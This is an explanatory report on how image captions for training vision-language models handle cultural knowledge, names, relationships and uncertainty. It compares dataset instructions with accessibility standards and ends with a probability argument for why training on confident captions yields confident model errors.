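A caption without explicit cultural content can still reflect its writer's culture. Van Miltenburg and colleagues describe an earlier study in which English-speaking annotators called a woman "Asian" and Chinese annotators called her "middle-aged". In another, Japanese workers captioned COCO images, most of which come from Europe and the United States, and used words like "foreign" and "overseas" so often that the researchers changed the guidelines to forbid them. Each group mentioned what seemed unusual to it. *Semantic and Expressive Variation in Image Captions Across Languages* (2023) cites psychological research that also found a difference in attention. Americans tended to describe the main object and its attributes, while Japanese participants tended to describe relations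 between objects. A model trained only on English captions, or on translations of them, therefore learns English speakers' habits of description.

### The case against

The main objection to including cultural knowledge in a caption is that the model may not be able to recognise what the annotator did. For example, a Dutch annotator can tell a street organ from a decorated trailer, but if a model trained on the caption can't, it can only guess, as with the time on the wristwatch.

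There is good evidence that models know far more about cultural objects than they can recognise. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos et al., 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,090 concepts, such as dishes, instruments and festivals, with 3,216 images. In one test, a model has to define a concept given only its name, and in another it has to name a concept given only an image. A language model grades the answers.

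| Model | Defining the concept from its name | Naming the concept from an image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (4 billion parameters) | 56.2 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-VL (32 billion parameters) | 77.4 | 36.3 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 82.8 | 43.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 90.5 | 44.6 |

The larger Qwen model gained 21 points at defining concepts but fewer than 2 at recognising them. Across models, the ability to define a concept correlated only weakly with the ability to recognise it (0.18 for GPT-5.2). OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better. The scores also don't separate fabrication from admitted ignorance, because a model that confidently names the wrong instrument loses the same point as one that answers "I don't know".

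Nikandrou and colleagues also tried to teach models the names they had missed, one concept at a time. After they fine-tuned only the projector of the smaller Qwen model on a single image, it named the concept 98.5% of the time in that image but only 25.1% of the time in another image of the same concept. Fine-tuning the last layer of the language model raised accuracy on the other image to 63.4%, and one specialised editing method reached 85.9%, with slightly less success on the original image. So a model can learn to give the right label for a training image without learning to recognise the concept. Ordinary training differs from this one-image correction because it shows a common concept many times, but many rare cultural concepts may appear only once or twice.

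Surroundings can also mislead models. In *World in a Frame* (2025), GPT-5 correctly identified the country a dish came from in 48.7% of images, but in only 25.0% when the dish appeared against a landmark or street background. *Seeing Symbols, Missing Cultures* (Yu, Chu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pictures of fire. The models recognised prominent Western festivals but often gave vague labels to less represented events. They also sometimes mistook emergencies for celebrations, a more serious error because it could get someone hurt.

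The most direct test of similar-looking alternatives comes from Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026), in *Once Correct, Still Wrong*. Their benchmark has 9,990 images from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa, each with one true statement and two false but culturally plausible ones. For a picture of a traditional dagger, the true statement calls it a khanjar, and the false ones call it a ceremonial sword for dances and a hunting knife. The model judges each statement separately. The researchers then calculate how often a model that accepted the true statement also accepted at least one false one:

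$$\text{CFHR} = \frac{\text{Acc}(Q^+) - \text{Acc}(\text{combined})}{\text{Acc}(Q^+)}$$

CFHR stands for counterfactual hallucination rate. $\text{Acc}(Q^+)$ is the share of images for which the model accepts the true statement, and $\text{Acc}(\text{combined})$ is the share for which it classifies all three statements correctly. Suppose a model accepts the true statement for 90 images out of 100 and also rejects both false ones for 72 of those 90. It fails to reject both false statements for the other 18, so its CFHR is 18/90, or 20%.

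With a plain true-or-false prompt, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL had a rate of 10% in English and 17% in Egyptian and Levantine Arabic. AIN, a model with further training on Arabic language and culture, had a rate of 14% in English and 79% in the dialects. So cultural training alone doesn't guarantee that a model can rule out plausible alternatives. But AIN's result may partly reflect a general tendency to agree, since in the dialects it accepted 97% of true statements and rejected only 38% of false ones. When the prompt asked it to answer and then give its evidence, its rate in the dialects fell to 43%.

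These figures don't estimate how often captions contain wrong cultural labels, because accepting a false statement is easier than writing one unprompted. Mousi and colleagues leave open whether the measure applies to captioning. People also found some of the distinctions hard. In a check of 15% of the dataset, pairs of annotators agreed about 78% of the time on whether the image supported a statement.

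### Replacing an image or accompanying it

Part of the dispute arises because AI researchers usually call two kinds of text "captions." *Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2021) separates descriptions, which replace an image for someone who can't see it, from captions, which accompany an image and add information. "A woman in a green coat holds an infant on a lawn" is a description, and "Anna with her nephew in Lisbon" is a caption. If the description were printed under the photograph, it would repeat what most readers can already see.

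Concadia is a dataset of 96,918 Wikipedia images, each with its alt text as the description, its caption, and the paragraph that follows it in the article. Proper names make up more than 26% of the text in the captions and more than 15% in the descriptions. A description that replaces an image may need names too, for example when the image is a news photograph of politicians. The difference in purpose between a description and a caption therefore doesn't by itself settle whether a name belongs.

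Kreiss and colleagues trained models to write each kind of text, with and without extra material. They scored the output with CIDEr, which measures how closely a text's wording matches a reference and gives more weight to distinctive words. The best model's scores were:

| What the model receives | Description | Accompanying caption |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| Image and a paragraph about another image | 0.22 | 0.10 |
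| Image and its own article paragraph | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| Image and the other text written for it | 1.18 | 1.14 |

The unrelated paragraph made almost no difference, so the gain comes from the content of the right paragraph, not from the extra text. Accompanying captions gained much more than descriptions, which suggests that much of the information in accompanying captions is in the article and not in the picture. A developer who trains a model on these captions without the articles is training it to produce names and events for which it has no source. However, CIDEr measures how closely a caption resembles reference captions, so it doesn't measure how many names the models invented.

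The researchers also asked people to rate texts for 300 of the images, and analysed the answers of 277 participants. Participants found the original descriptions more useful for imagining the picture, while the captions gave them more information that they couldn't have learned from the image. The same was true of texts written by the weakest of the three models, so even a weak model learns the purpose of its training text. A model trained on an unlabelled mixture of descriptions and captions has no clear signal about when to describe and when to add information.

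Kreiss and colleagues class COCO and Flickr30k as description datasets. Like Flickr30k's creators, they assume that annotators who see no context will describe only what the image shows. The unwarranted inferences in Flickr30k's captions are evidence against this assumption.

### Adding cultural knowledge on purpose

Some developers deliberately add cultural content to training data. They take it from different places, and most don't give the model the source.

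Buettner, Emmerson and Kovashka (2025), in *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity*, take cultural knowledge from native speakers' captions. They want to improve on machine translation, which turns an English speaker's "lunch box" into Japanese even where a Japanese speaker would have written "bento box". For each training image, they find a similar image that has both an English caption and a Japanese or German one. They give a vision-language model the training image, its English caption and this pair of example captions, and ask it to rewrite the training image's caption with changes in style, detail and word choice like those between the pair. Software then translates the result. Given a Japanese example that mentions a snowboarder's blue clothing, the model added a red hat to a caption about a skier.

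They tested the rewrites by training a system that matches images with texts. They scored it by mean recall, which averages how often the right match appears in the top 1, 5 and 10 results when searching from image to text and from text to image. Adding the rewrites raised mean recall from 38.5 to 41.2 in Japanese and from 37.4 to 38.8 in German. Combining them with two other kinds of rewriting raised the Japanese score to 42.0, compared with 44.7 for captions written by native speakers. The Japanese-style rewrites did not help Chinese or Czech more than general rewording did, so each language may need its own examples.

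These gains show that the rewritten captions are closer to what native speakers write, but not that they are more accurate. The rewriting model could see the image and had instructions to make only correct changes, but Buettner and colleagues did not measure fabricated detail. If the model wrote "bento box" for any lunch box with compartments, matching might still improve, since many of those boxes would be bento boxes.

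In *Grounding Multilingual Multimodal LLMs With Cultural Knowledge*, Nyandwi, Song and colleagues (2025) used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to build CulturalGround, a dataset of 22 million question-answer pairs. They selected people, places, foods and objects connected with 42 countries, collected one to three images of each, and filled in question templates in 39 languages. A picture of Albert Einstein might come with the question "Where was this person born?" and an answer that names both Einstein and Ulm. A language model made the wording more natural and kept the name out of the question, and a vision-language model removed examples whose image didn't fit.

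The trained model receives the image and the question but not the Wikidata entry, so it has to recognise Einstein and then recall his birthplace. Training updated only the projector and the language model, leaving the vision encoder fixed. If the encoder discards the details that distinguish two similar garments, training on the garments' names can't restore them.

The model trained on CulturalGround started from *Pangea* (2024), an existing multilingual model whose training material already included new captions for the LAION-Cultural image set and instructions about multicultural understanding. Further training on CulturalGround raised its accuracy at recognising named entities from 66.0% to 81.1%, so many of the labels were learnable. On CVQA, a test of culturally diverse questions, accuracy rose only from 56.9% to 59.1%, with considerable improvement on questions about heritage but hardly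 any on those about festivals. These scores count right answers, so they can't show whether the model also became more willing to give a confident wrong name to something unfamiliar, which is the main worry about this kind of training.

### Names in news captions

In news captioning, it is easier to supply a source for details the image doesn't show, because the article is usually available. For *MUNIChus*, Chen, Plum and colleagues (2026) collected BBC photographs, captions and articles in nine languages, with 145,314 images for training and 8,993 for testing. The model receives the image and an excerpt from the article, with a prompt to name people, places and organisations. It can therefore have a legitimate source for a name that nobody could identify from the photograph alone.

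Fine-tuning on these examples worked much better than prompting alone. The best fine-tuned model averaged a CIDEr score of 56.3, compared with 36.2 for the best prompted model, GPT-4o. Two ordinary captioning systems that received only the image scored 4.0 and 1.3. These scores are on a different scale from Concadia's. The low image-only scores fit the idea that news captions depend on the article, but the systems also differ in size and training. Concadia's comparison is better evidence because it tested the same model with different inputs.

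The MUNIChus scores don't measure how often models invent names. Chen and colleagues considered comparing the names in the generated and original captions, but decided against it because name-finding software works poorly in languages such as Sinhala and Urdu. That comparison also wouldn't have shown whether a name missing from the original caption was invented or came from the article. In the original caption for one photograph, Joseph and Thomas are walking because their mother was a nurse at a hospice. GPT-4o wrote that they were tackling the Val De Terres hill for a hospice fundraiser. The hill isn't in the original caption, but it could well be in the article. Someone would have to check the output against the text the model received to find out.

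A model can misidentify people in a photograph even when it has the article. The article may name two people while the photograph shows three, and a model that copies both names still has to match them to the right people. The excerpt may also leave out the paragraph that identifies them.

Other systems search for the missing context. *Beyond Vision* (Nguyen, Dao and colleagues, 2025) retrieves outside text related to an image and passes it to a language model with a basic caption, so the final caption can include names and events that aren't visible. This gives the added facts a source, but only if the retrieved text is about the right event.

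### A test for each stated fact

The evidence on both sides supports asking whether the model can recover each fact in a caption from the image and its other inputs. The answer depends on those inputs as well as on the sentence.

| Stated fact | What the model receives | Can it recover the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| The object is a street organ | Image | Yes, if it can tell street organs from similar objects |
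| The older woman is the grandmother | Image | No |
| The man in the picture was born in Ulm | Image and question | Only if it recognises Einstein and knows the birthplace |
| The walkers are Joseph and Thomas | Image and article | Yes, if the article makes clear who they are |
| The walkers are Joseph and Thomas | Image | No, unless it already knows them by sight |

Developers can check cultural labels with the methods described above. They can ask the model to name the same kind of object in images it hasn't trained on, and offer it plausible wrong labels to see whether it rejects them. For names and events, they can remove the article and see whether the model still states them. If it does, the information came from recognition, memory or a guess, and developers need to find out which.

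The test is about a particular model, so the best caption for training may differ from the best one for a reader, and "street organ" can still be a good caption for people. If a model can't tell a nadaswaram, a South Indian wind instrument, from its relatives, "a wooden wind instrument with a flared bell" may be the most specific description it can support. A developer who wants the specific name can improve the model's recognition, or supply the name's source both in training and when people use the model.

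## What do accessibility standards ask for, and how do dataset instructions differ?

People described images for blind readers long before anyone trained a model on captions. Accessibility standards cover alt text and audio description, a spoken commentary on films, television, theatre or exhibitions. Writing these standards has meant deciding when to name people, when to interpret and what to do when unsure. Most dataset instructions leave at least some of those decisions to the annotator.

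Most of the guidance comes from professional experience. The American Council of the Blind's *Audio Description Standards* (2009), a committee's draft compiled from existing documents, acknowledges that those documents generally don't result from scientific research. NCAM and the DIAGRAM Center's *Image Description Guidelines* (2015), which two American accessibility centres wrote for people describing images in textbooks, have a firmer basis in research, including surveys of blind and low-vision scientists and mathematicians and tests with visually impaired students. But that research dealt with images in science and mathematics texts, and the centres added the general rules and the advice on photographs later.

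### Purpose and context

Standards for describing still images generally start with the image's purpose. The *Images Tutorial* from W3C, the consortium that develops web standards, uses a photograph of a bird as an example. A website about birds may need to describe the bird's exact type and appearance, while one about parks may need only a brief mention. W3C's *Tips and Tricks* suggests that writers imagine reading the page aloud over the phone to someone who needs to understand it.

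NCAM and the DIAGRAM Center tell writers to read the surrounding text and consider who the reader is. In one of their examples, the description of a set of cell division drawings in a biology textbook lists only the names of the stages, because the drawings accompany an end-of-chapter exercise and students have already learned what each stage looks like. Getty's *Alt Text*, a guide for the art institution's digital books, also asks writers to work out from the surrounding text why the book includes the image. The international standard on text alternatives, from ISO/IEC (2019), tells writers to identify an image's purpose before its content, and then to rank each piece of information from essential to unimportant based on the context.

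Taken far enough, this approach can produce alt text that doesn't describe the picture at all. In an example from W3C's *Informative Images*, a company's website uses a stock photograph of a happy family to suggest that the company welcomes families. The recommended alt text is "We're family-friendly", which tells screen reader users the photograph's purpose but doesn't mention the people in it.

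That text works well on the website but makes poor training data. If a developer scrapes the photograph and its alt text without the page, the example teaches the model to caption a smiling family with a slogan. Conceptual Captions came from web alt text in this way. Better alt text would therefore not necessarily give developers better captions, because a writer can follow the standards exactly and still produce text that makes sense only on its original page.

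### "Describe only what you see"

NCAM and the DIAGRAM Center tell writers to describe only the appearance and actions they see, not emotions or possible intentions, and to let readers form their own opinions. Their examples are less strict. One describes a photograph of blue sky "peeking" through storm clouds over the Grand Canyon in early September, though nothing about the sky or clouds establishes the month. NCAM and the DIAGRAM Center justify "peeking" because it suits the tone of the surrounding text, which describes a violent storm, but they don't mention that the month departs from their rule. GBH, the broadcaster that runs NCAM, kept the example when it reposted the guidelines as *Style and Language* (2026).

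Another example describes a puffin standing on a rocky mound covered in white excrement. The photograph shows only a white coating, and the writer inferred what it was. Few people who know seabirds would object, and the excrement is the reason for including the picture, because the page is about acid eroding rock. Even a strict rule about visible content seems to allow inferences that an informed viewer would make confidently.

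Cooper Hewitt's *Guidelines for Image Description*, from the Smithsonian's design museum, make that allowance explicit. Writers should generally keep to what they can see, but should add interpretive knowledge when it helps readers understand the image. For example, the museum's description of an icon of a person in a wheelchair mentions that the figure leans forward with one arm stretched back, then explains that this shows the person moving without assistance. In a description of a Spanish Civil War poster, the museum identifies one figure as a fascist and capitalist, and mentions the suit, monocle, swastika pin and bag that indicate this.

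In both cases the reader gets the visible evidence along with the interpretation, whereas the Flickr30k caption in which a boss scolds a worker gives only the conclusion. Cooper Hewitt doesn't always include the evidence. Its description of a portrait of Michelle Obama mentions a "calm and commanding gaze" without describing the eyes or face that give this impression.

Other guides also allow some interpretation. The Carnegie Museum of Art's *Image Descriptions* asks for the mood of an image if it is apparent, and says that choosing equivalent text is often a matter of interpretation. The ISO/IEC standard separates subjective from objective content and has a clause on including subjective information in text alternatives.

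### Names and relationships

The standards disagree about names. Cooper Hewitt recommends both naming a recognisable person and describing what they look like, though it may not be appropriate to identify someone who isn't a public figure. Carleton University's *Alt text should appear on some images* puts names in the visible caption instead of the alt text, which should describe people by characteristics such as age, race and gender. However, in an example from a University of Minnesota Duluth web guide, the alt text of a newsletter photograph names a man and adds "with daughter". The guide also says that no single alt text is correct for a given image.

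Practice in naming people also varies in audio description. The *Description Key* from the Described and Captioned Media Program, which covers educational video in the United States, tells describers to identify people consistently by name. Yet in an episode of *Elmo's World* that it presents as an example, the describer names the regular *Sesame Street* characters but identifies celebrity guests by their appearance. Ofcom's *Guidelines on Providing TV and On Demand Access Services*, from the British broadcasting regulator, give a reason to withhold a name temporarily: the plot may depend on viewers not knowing it yet.

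Suppose the photograph of Anna holding her sister's son appeared in a family newsletter. A writer following the Duluth example could put "Anna with her nephew" in the alt text. Under Carleton's rule, those words would go in the caption, and the alt text would describe a woman holding an infant and give her approximate age. If the photograph were a stock image, W3C would advise against identifying anyone.

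In each case, the writer already knows who the people are. The American Council of the Blind explicitly says that describers should specify a relationship, such as mother or brother-in-law, only if it is known. None of this guidance supports writing "a mother" just because a woman is holding a baby. But the habit is hard to avoid. Even W3C calls the people in its stock photograph a family, though the models may not be related.

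### Race, gender and age

Getty tells writers not to mention skin tone or race unless the surrounding text gives a compelling reason. Carleton University says alt text should normally describe race. Cooper Hewitt recommends describing skin tone, in terms such as "medium-dark", where it is clearly visible, and allows writers to state an ethnic identity that they know and have verified.

Audio description seems to have moved towards including race. According to Dicapta (2024), older guidelines generally recommended leaving it out, with specific exceptions. Dicapta distinguishes physical attributes, which a describer can put into words, from ethnicity, which depends on the describer's cultural interpretation. Ofcom now suggests that mentioning ethnicity or disability can convey how diverse a programme is. It also warns against describing skin colour only for characters from ethnic minorities,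 because listeners would then assume that everyone else is white. The American Council of the Blind gives the same warning, but would mention race only when it is known and vital to understanding the content. The University of Hawaii's *AD Conventions (Principles)* summarises a comparison of guidelines from six countries, which found general agreement on what to describe and how to word it, although some of the guidelines did not address race.

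Cooper Hewitt tells writers not to assume gender, but to describe it where a person clearly performs it or the writer can verify it. In one of its two examples, a drawing of a concept car, the museum calls the blond driver a man and the person in a red bikini a woman, because the drawing presents gender clearly and gender matters to the content. In the other, a photograph of two visitors playing in an installation, it calls both of them "person". One wears a halter top and the other has long hair, which many COCO annotators would probably have taken as enough to write "woman". The Carnegie Museum of Art's simpler rule is to use "person" or "figure" unless the title of the work gives a gender.

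Age is also hard to classify as visible or inferred. The researchers who read the *Face2Text* descriptions could not agree on it, and the standards are similarly divided. Cooper Hewitt lists age words, from "baby" to "older person". The American Council of the Blind points out that nobody sees a person's age directly and asks describers to mention the features that suggest it, but permits phrases such as "in his sixties" when time is short.

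### What to do when unsure

Getty gives the clearest instruction about doubt, telling writers not to guess and to leave out anything they are unsure of. This keeps errors out, but readers can't tell whether a missing detail was absent from the image, unimportant or uncertain. A model trained on such captions might learn to avoid doubtful details, but it would have no examples of how to express uncertainty.

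NCAM and the DIAGRAM Center take a different approach to a graph with bracketed numbers that neither the caption nor the text explains. They advise the writer to include the numbers without guessing what they mean. The accompanying description also says that all values read off the graph are approximate. A similar description of Anna's photograph would mention a wristwatch without giving a time, or give a time and call it approximate.

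Under a related DCMP rule for video, describers may indicate that time has passed, but should not say how much unless objective evidence supports it.

These guides rarely give explicit advice on hedging, although their examples do contain hedges. Cooper Hewitt describes wallpaper in which some fronds "appear to be" from a fern or palm tree and a monkey "seems to be" catching bubbles. The Carnegie Museum of Art asks writers to be as unambiguous as possible. A writer could take that as a reason to write "palm" without a hedge, though the museum probably meant to discourage confusing wording.

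### The dispute over objectivity

Audio describers have long disagreed about how to describe emotion. The American Council of the Blind takes the strict side, with the motto "what you see is what you say". A describer should say that a man is clenching his fist, not that he is furious. When a character dies, the describer should say that his head lolls back and his eyes close, without announcing the death. The University of Illinois' *Learning To See* teaches the same rule and compares the describer to a "verbal camera lens".

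The argument for this position is that listeners should be able to interpret the scene for themselves. A sighted viewer sees the fist and decides whether the man is angry, but a listener who hears only "he is furious" has to accept the describer's judgement, which may be wrong and which the listener usually can't check. Describers also differ among themselves. The American Council of the Blind compares them to eyewitnesses, and notes that twenty witnesses may give twenty versions of the same event. In drama, a describer can also change the story by saying whether a character is dead or asleep when the director left it unclear.

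The opposing argument is that a strictly physical description often gives the listener less than the viewer gets. Sighted people usually take in the face, posture and situation together and see an angry man, without first working out his anger from separate muscle movements. Clenched fists alone could mean anger, fear or cold. A describer with three seconds between lines of dialogue can say "furious" but can't list all the cues that rule out fear or cold.

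Ofcom partly supports this side. It wants audio description to offer an equivalent experience, in entertainment as well as information, and it allows qualitative judgements that convey meaning or humour. If a joke depends on a shirt being ugly, the describer can call it ugly. Ofcom also notes that audiences prefer different styles and suggests that broadcasters try both neutral and more subjective ones.

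ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2015), the international guidance on audio description, compares the work to translation because both involve subjective decisions. Its examples of such decisions are vocabulary, tone, speed, intonation and expression, which all concern how a describer words and delivers a description. Supporters of interpretation can cite the comparison, but these examples don't justify guessing at facts.

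The strict position is also hard to follow consistently. The American Council of the Blind recommends lively verbs such as "sashay" and "saunter" in place of "walk", but "saunter" also implies that the person is relaxed. It also asks describers to check that they have conveyed the emotion of a scene correctly. DCMP tells describers not to state inferred emotions and generally to avoid terms such as "flashback", but accepts that describers sometimes have to tell young children outright what is happening.

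The Canadian writer Joe Clark takes a position between the two. He says describers should mention any obvious emotional state but should not describe what is invisible, such as reasoning or motivation. A describer could call a man who is red in the face and shouting "furious", but not "furious that she lied to him" unless the film has established that. This rule is close to the distinction between inferred content in general and unwarranted inference. However, it depends heavily on what counts as obvious, and the Flickr30k annotators who saw a boss scolding a worker may well have found that obvious.

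Both sides of the dispute accept that a describer should be accurate, but they disagree about whether an emotion that viewers readily see counts as visible. Whatever listeners prefer, physical wording has an advantage for training a model, because a developer can check for a clenched fist more easily than for fury. Physical wording still isn't safe, though, because a fist in the background may be too small for the model to make out.

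### Standards and datasets compared

The table sets this guidance beside the dataset instructions covered earlier. Dataset entries refer to published instructions only.

| Issue | Accessibility and audio description standards | Dataset instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Reader and purpose | W3C, Getty and NCAM and the DIAGRAM Center make them the starting point | COCO's rules and PixMo-Cap's questions mention neither; VizWiz-Captions names a blind reader |
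| Context | Writers read the surrounding text | COCO and Flickr8k supplied only the image; DOCCI and ImageInWords allowed some outside information |
| Emotion and interpretation | DCMP excludes inferred emotion; Clark accepts obvious emotion; Cooper Hewitt accepts interpretation that aids understanding | No rule on emotion in COCO; ImageInWords wants the mood but allows only what visual cues support |
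| Relationships | American Council of the Blind: only if known | No rule in COCO or PixMo-Cap |
| Gender and race | Cooper Hewitt bars assumptions about gender; Getty usually omits race; Carleton University includes both | No rule in COCO or PixMo-Cap; ImageInWords bars guesses about gender and ancestry |
| Names | Cooper Hewitt names recognisable people; Carleton University leaves names to the caption | COCO bans names of people; DOCCI wants names of landmarks |
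| Uncertainty | Getty omits the detail; NCAM and the DIAGRAM Center report unexplained numbers without guessing their meaning | Mostly no rule; ImageInWords omits some details; VizWiz-Captions lets annotators reject an unrecognisable image |

Accessibility writers usually know whom they are writing for and why the image is there, while most dataset annotators have little more than the picture and a list of rules. This difference is clearer than any in strictness, because accessibility standards aren't always stricter than dataset instructions. COCO's ban on naming people is stricter than Cooper Hewitt's rule, and the ImageInWords guidelines on gender resemble Cooper Hewitt's.

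This difference also affects what "if known" means. A museum writer can look up a painting's title, and a newsletter editor can ask Anna whose baby it is, but a COCO worker could do neither. Even if a developer copied "state a relationship only if it is known" into annotation instructions and gave annotators the facts, the model would still receive only the image.

### Does a missing purpose invite speculation?

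Van Miltenburg (2020), in *On the use of human reference data for evaluating automatic image descriptions*, argues that crowdworkers who see an image with no context can hardly describe it without interpreting it, which often means filling in missing details. If a photograph of two people in an office came from a company's annual report, its caption might say who they were. An annotator who doesn't have that source may make up a story about a boss and a worker in order to write a sensible sentence.

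Van Miltenburg also draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which people adjust what they say to the purpose of the exchange. An annotator who doesn't know the purpose can't judge which details matter, so annotators will make different choices. A little evidence suggests that annotators notice the problem. Desmond Elliott told van Miltenburg that workers writing German captions for Multi30K, a multilingual dataset built on Flickr30k images, discussed the task's purpose with one another on online forums.

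The argument is plausible, but van Miltenburg does not test it. Researchers could test it directly by giving two groups of annotators the same images and rules, telling only one group who will read the captions and why, and counting the unwarranted inferences in each group's captions. The forum discussions show that workers wanted to know the purpose of the captions, but not that knowing it would have made them speculate less.

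A stated purpose could even encourage inference. W3C's "We're family-friendly" follows directly from the purpose of the photograph. Van Miltenburg also cites the Expressive Captions Dataset, whose creators interviewed potential visually impaired users and then asked crowdworkers to write about emotional content. Telling annotators about the reader may therefore change which inferences they make without reducing how many they make. To reduce the number, the instructions would also have to explain what counts as sufficient evidence.

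Van Miltenburg proposes that researchers combine studies of what visually impaired people want with studies of what annotators write, and use both to draft more detailed guidelines. Researchers would then build automatic checks for whether a description follows the guidelines, perhaps inside the writing interface so that annotators get feedback as they type. Software could easily flag the word "mother" in a caption, but someone would still have to decide whether the image supports it.

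### VizWiz-Captions, a dataset with a reader

VizWiz-Captions combines features of both traditions. *Captioning Images Taken by People Who Are Blind* (Gurari, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced the dataset, which contains about 39,000 photographs taken by blind people, each with five crowdsourced captions. Annotators were told to describe what may be important to a person who is blind.

Van Miltenburg considers this a notable improvement on earlier datasets and hopes it makes the captions more uniform. But the other instructions are mostly prohibitions. Much like COCO's rules, they forbid speculation about what people might be saying or thinking, and descriptions of past or future events. Annotators know who the reader is but get little positive guidance on what that reader needs.

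Describing an image for "a person who is blind" is also a much vaguer purpose than those in the accessibility standards. Someone who photographs a tin may want to know what is in it, whether it has expired or how long to cook it. The W3C approach would have the writer find out which, but an annotator who sees only the photograph has to guess or try to cover everything.

The dataset's most unusual feature is that annotators could report when an image's quality problems were too severe for them to recognise its content. Such problems are common because people who can't see the viewfinder often take blurred, dark or badly framed photographs. COCO's instructions gave annotators no similar option. A developer who keeps these responses in the training data gives a model examples where the correct output is that the content can't be recognised. Filtering them out as useless captions leaves only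 images that someone managed to describe.

The option applies to the whole image, though. It suits a completely black photograph, but not an otherwise sharp picture of a medicine bottle with a blurred label. For the bottle, the annotator has to write a normal caption and decide whether to mention the label, guess at it or say it is unreadable. The Flickr30k photographs of people holding babies present a similar problem, because the images are clear and only the relationship between the person and the baby is in doubt.

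### What blind readers want

Blind readers don't all want the same description, and one reader may want different things in different places. In *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, Stangl, Morris and Gurari (2020) interviewed 28 people who were blind or had low vision about images from news sites, social media, online shops, dating sites and other sources. The participants' preferences varied with the source and the surrounding context. This supports the standards' emphasis on purpose and suggests that one very thorough caption would not serve every reader.

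Readers may want details that can't be determined from a photograph. For *It's Complicated*, Bennett, Gleason and colleagues (2021) interviewed screen reader users who were also Black, Indigenous, people of colour, non-binary or transgender. The interviewees discussed when race, gender and disability matter in a description, and what can go wrong when a person or an AI system misrepresents them. Leaving out race could withhold something important to these readers, but a guess could misrepresent the person in the picture. Interviews like these can show why people hold a preference, but not how common it is among blind readers as a whole.

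For *Misfitting With AI* (2024), Alharbi, Lor and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people about how they check AI descriptions for errors. Participants experimented with the system, relied on non-visual skills, asked sighted people in some situations, and compared results from different devices. Comparing devices works best when they make different mistakes. If two models were trained on captions that follow the same conventions, both might call the woman holding a baby a mother, and their agreement would be no more reliable than that of two annotators who share a stereotype.

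Checking a caption takes effort, and readers may not realise that they need to do it. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) first observed and interviewed a small group of blind and visually impaired people, who trusted automatic captions a great deal. When a caption didn't fit its post, participants often invented details to reconcile the two instead of concluding that the caption was wrong. Readers can therefore compound an unflagged error by adding their own inferences to the model's.

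The researchers then ran an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people, varying how the captions expressed confidence. Participants were more likely to blame a mismatch on the caption when the wording emphasised the chance that it was wrong rather than the chance that it was right. This is good evidence that flagging doubt can help readers judge what they hear. It doesn't establish that they would want every inferred detail flagged, because the wording expressed confidence in the caption as a whole. Such wording doesn't tell a reader whether to doubt the woman, the baby or the word "mother".

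## How does training turn an annotator's habit into a model's assertion?

A caption writer who knows that a woman is the baby's mother has no reason to write "perhaps". A model trained on the caption gets the sentence but not the knowledge behind it. Training then pushes the model to write the same kind of sentence, with the same confidence, about women whose relationship to the baby it can't determine. This argument uses only basic probability theory. Most of the experiments that support it used text, but a few recent ones used images.

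### What the loss rewards

Take a group of photographs that each show a woman holding an infant on a lawn, where nothing the model extracts from the image indicates how the two are related. Let $q$ be the share of captions in the group that contain "mother", and $p$ the probability that the model gives to that word. Since the model can't tell the photographs apart, it has to use the same $p$ for all of them. Its average loss on the word is

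$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

The loss is lowest where its slope is zero:

$$-\frac{q}{p} + \frac{1-q}{1-p} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = q$$

So the best the model can do is learn how often writers use the word for such images. More generally, if $h$ stands for whatever the writer knows and the model can't determine, the ideal model gives a caption $a$ for an image $x$ the probability

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, h)$$

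Here $P(a \mid x, h)$ is the probability that a writer who knows $h$ would write $a$, and $P(h \mid x)$ is how common $h$ is among images that look like $x$ to the model.

The loss penalises overconfidence only in the probabilities a model assigns to words. If 80% of the captions contain "mother", a model that gives the word a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.50 (using natural logarithms), while one that gives it 0.99 has a loss of 0.93. A well-trained model would therefore have the odds about right, but its sentences would not express them. Writers who knew the relationship wrote "mother" or "aunt" without hedging. A pretrained language model can write "perhaps", but training on each of these captions makes it less likely to do so here. It ends up with an 80% chance of writing one confident sentence and a 20% chance of writing another, and the reader sees only the sentence it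 produces, without the odds.

### A thousand park photographs

Suppose the training data contains 1,000 photographs like Anna's, which the model can't tell apart. In 800 of them the woman is the infant's mother, and in 200 she is an aunt. The writers knew which was which, so every caption is true. The trained model then captions new photographs with the same mix of mothers and aunts.

If the model always outputs the likeliest word, it writes "mother" every time and is wrong for 20% of the photographs. If it samples words according to their probabilities, it writes "mother" for a random 80% of the photographs and "aunt" for the rest. It then correctly writes "mother" for 64% of the photographs (0.8 × 0.8) and "aunt" for 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so it is wrong for the other 32%. Lowering the sampling temperature makes likely words likelier. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "mother" rises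 to 94% and the error rate falls to about 24%.

The result depends heavily on what the annotators wrote. In the table, a caption counts as wrong only if it makes a false statement, and "perhaps the mother" counts as a true statement of possibility.

| The 1,000 training captions | Wrong if the model picks the likeliest word | Wrong if it samples |
|---|---|---|
| 800 "mother", 200 "aunt", all true | 20% | 32% |
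| 1,000 "mother", of which 200 are false | 20% | 20% |
| 400 "mother", 100 "aunt", 500 "woman", all true | 0% | 16% |
| 1,000 "perhaps the mother" | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 "woman" | 0% | 0% |

The 200 false captions come from writers who didn't know the relationship and all guessed "mother". If a developer corrected them to "aunt", every caption would be true, but the sampling model's error rate would rise from 20% to 32%, because the model would now use both words without being able to see which one is right.

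When some writers leave the relationship out, the effect depends on how the model picks its words. If the model samples them, the error rate falls in proportion, so it halves when half the writers put "woman". If the model always picks the most likely word, the error rate stays at 20% until "woman" overtakes "mother", which happens when about 44% of writers use it, and then drops to zero. So a modest change in annotation instructions could appear to do nothing in one experiment and solve the problem in another.

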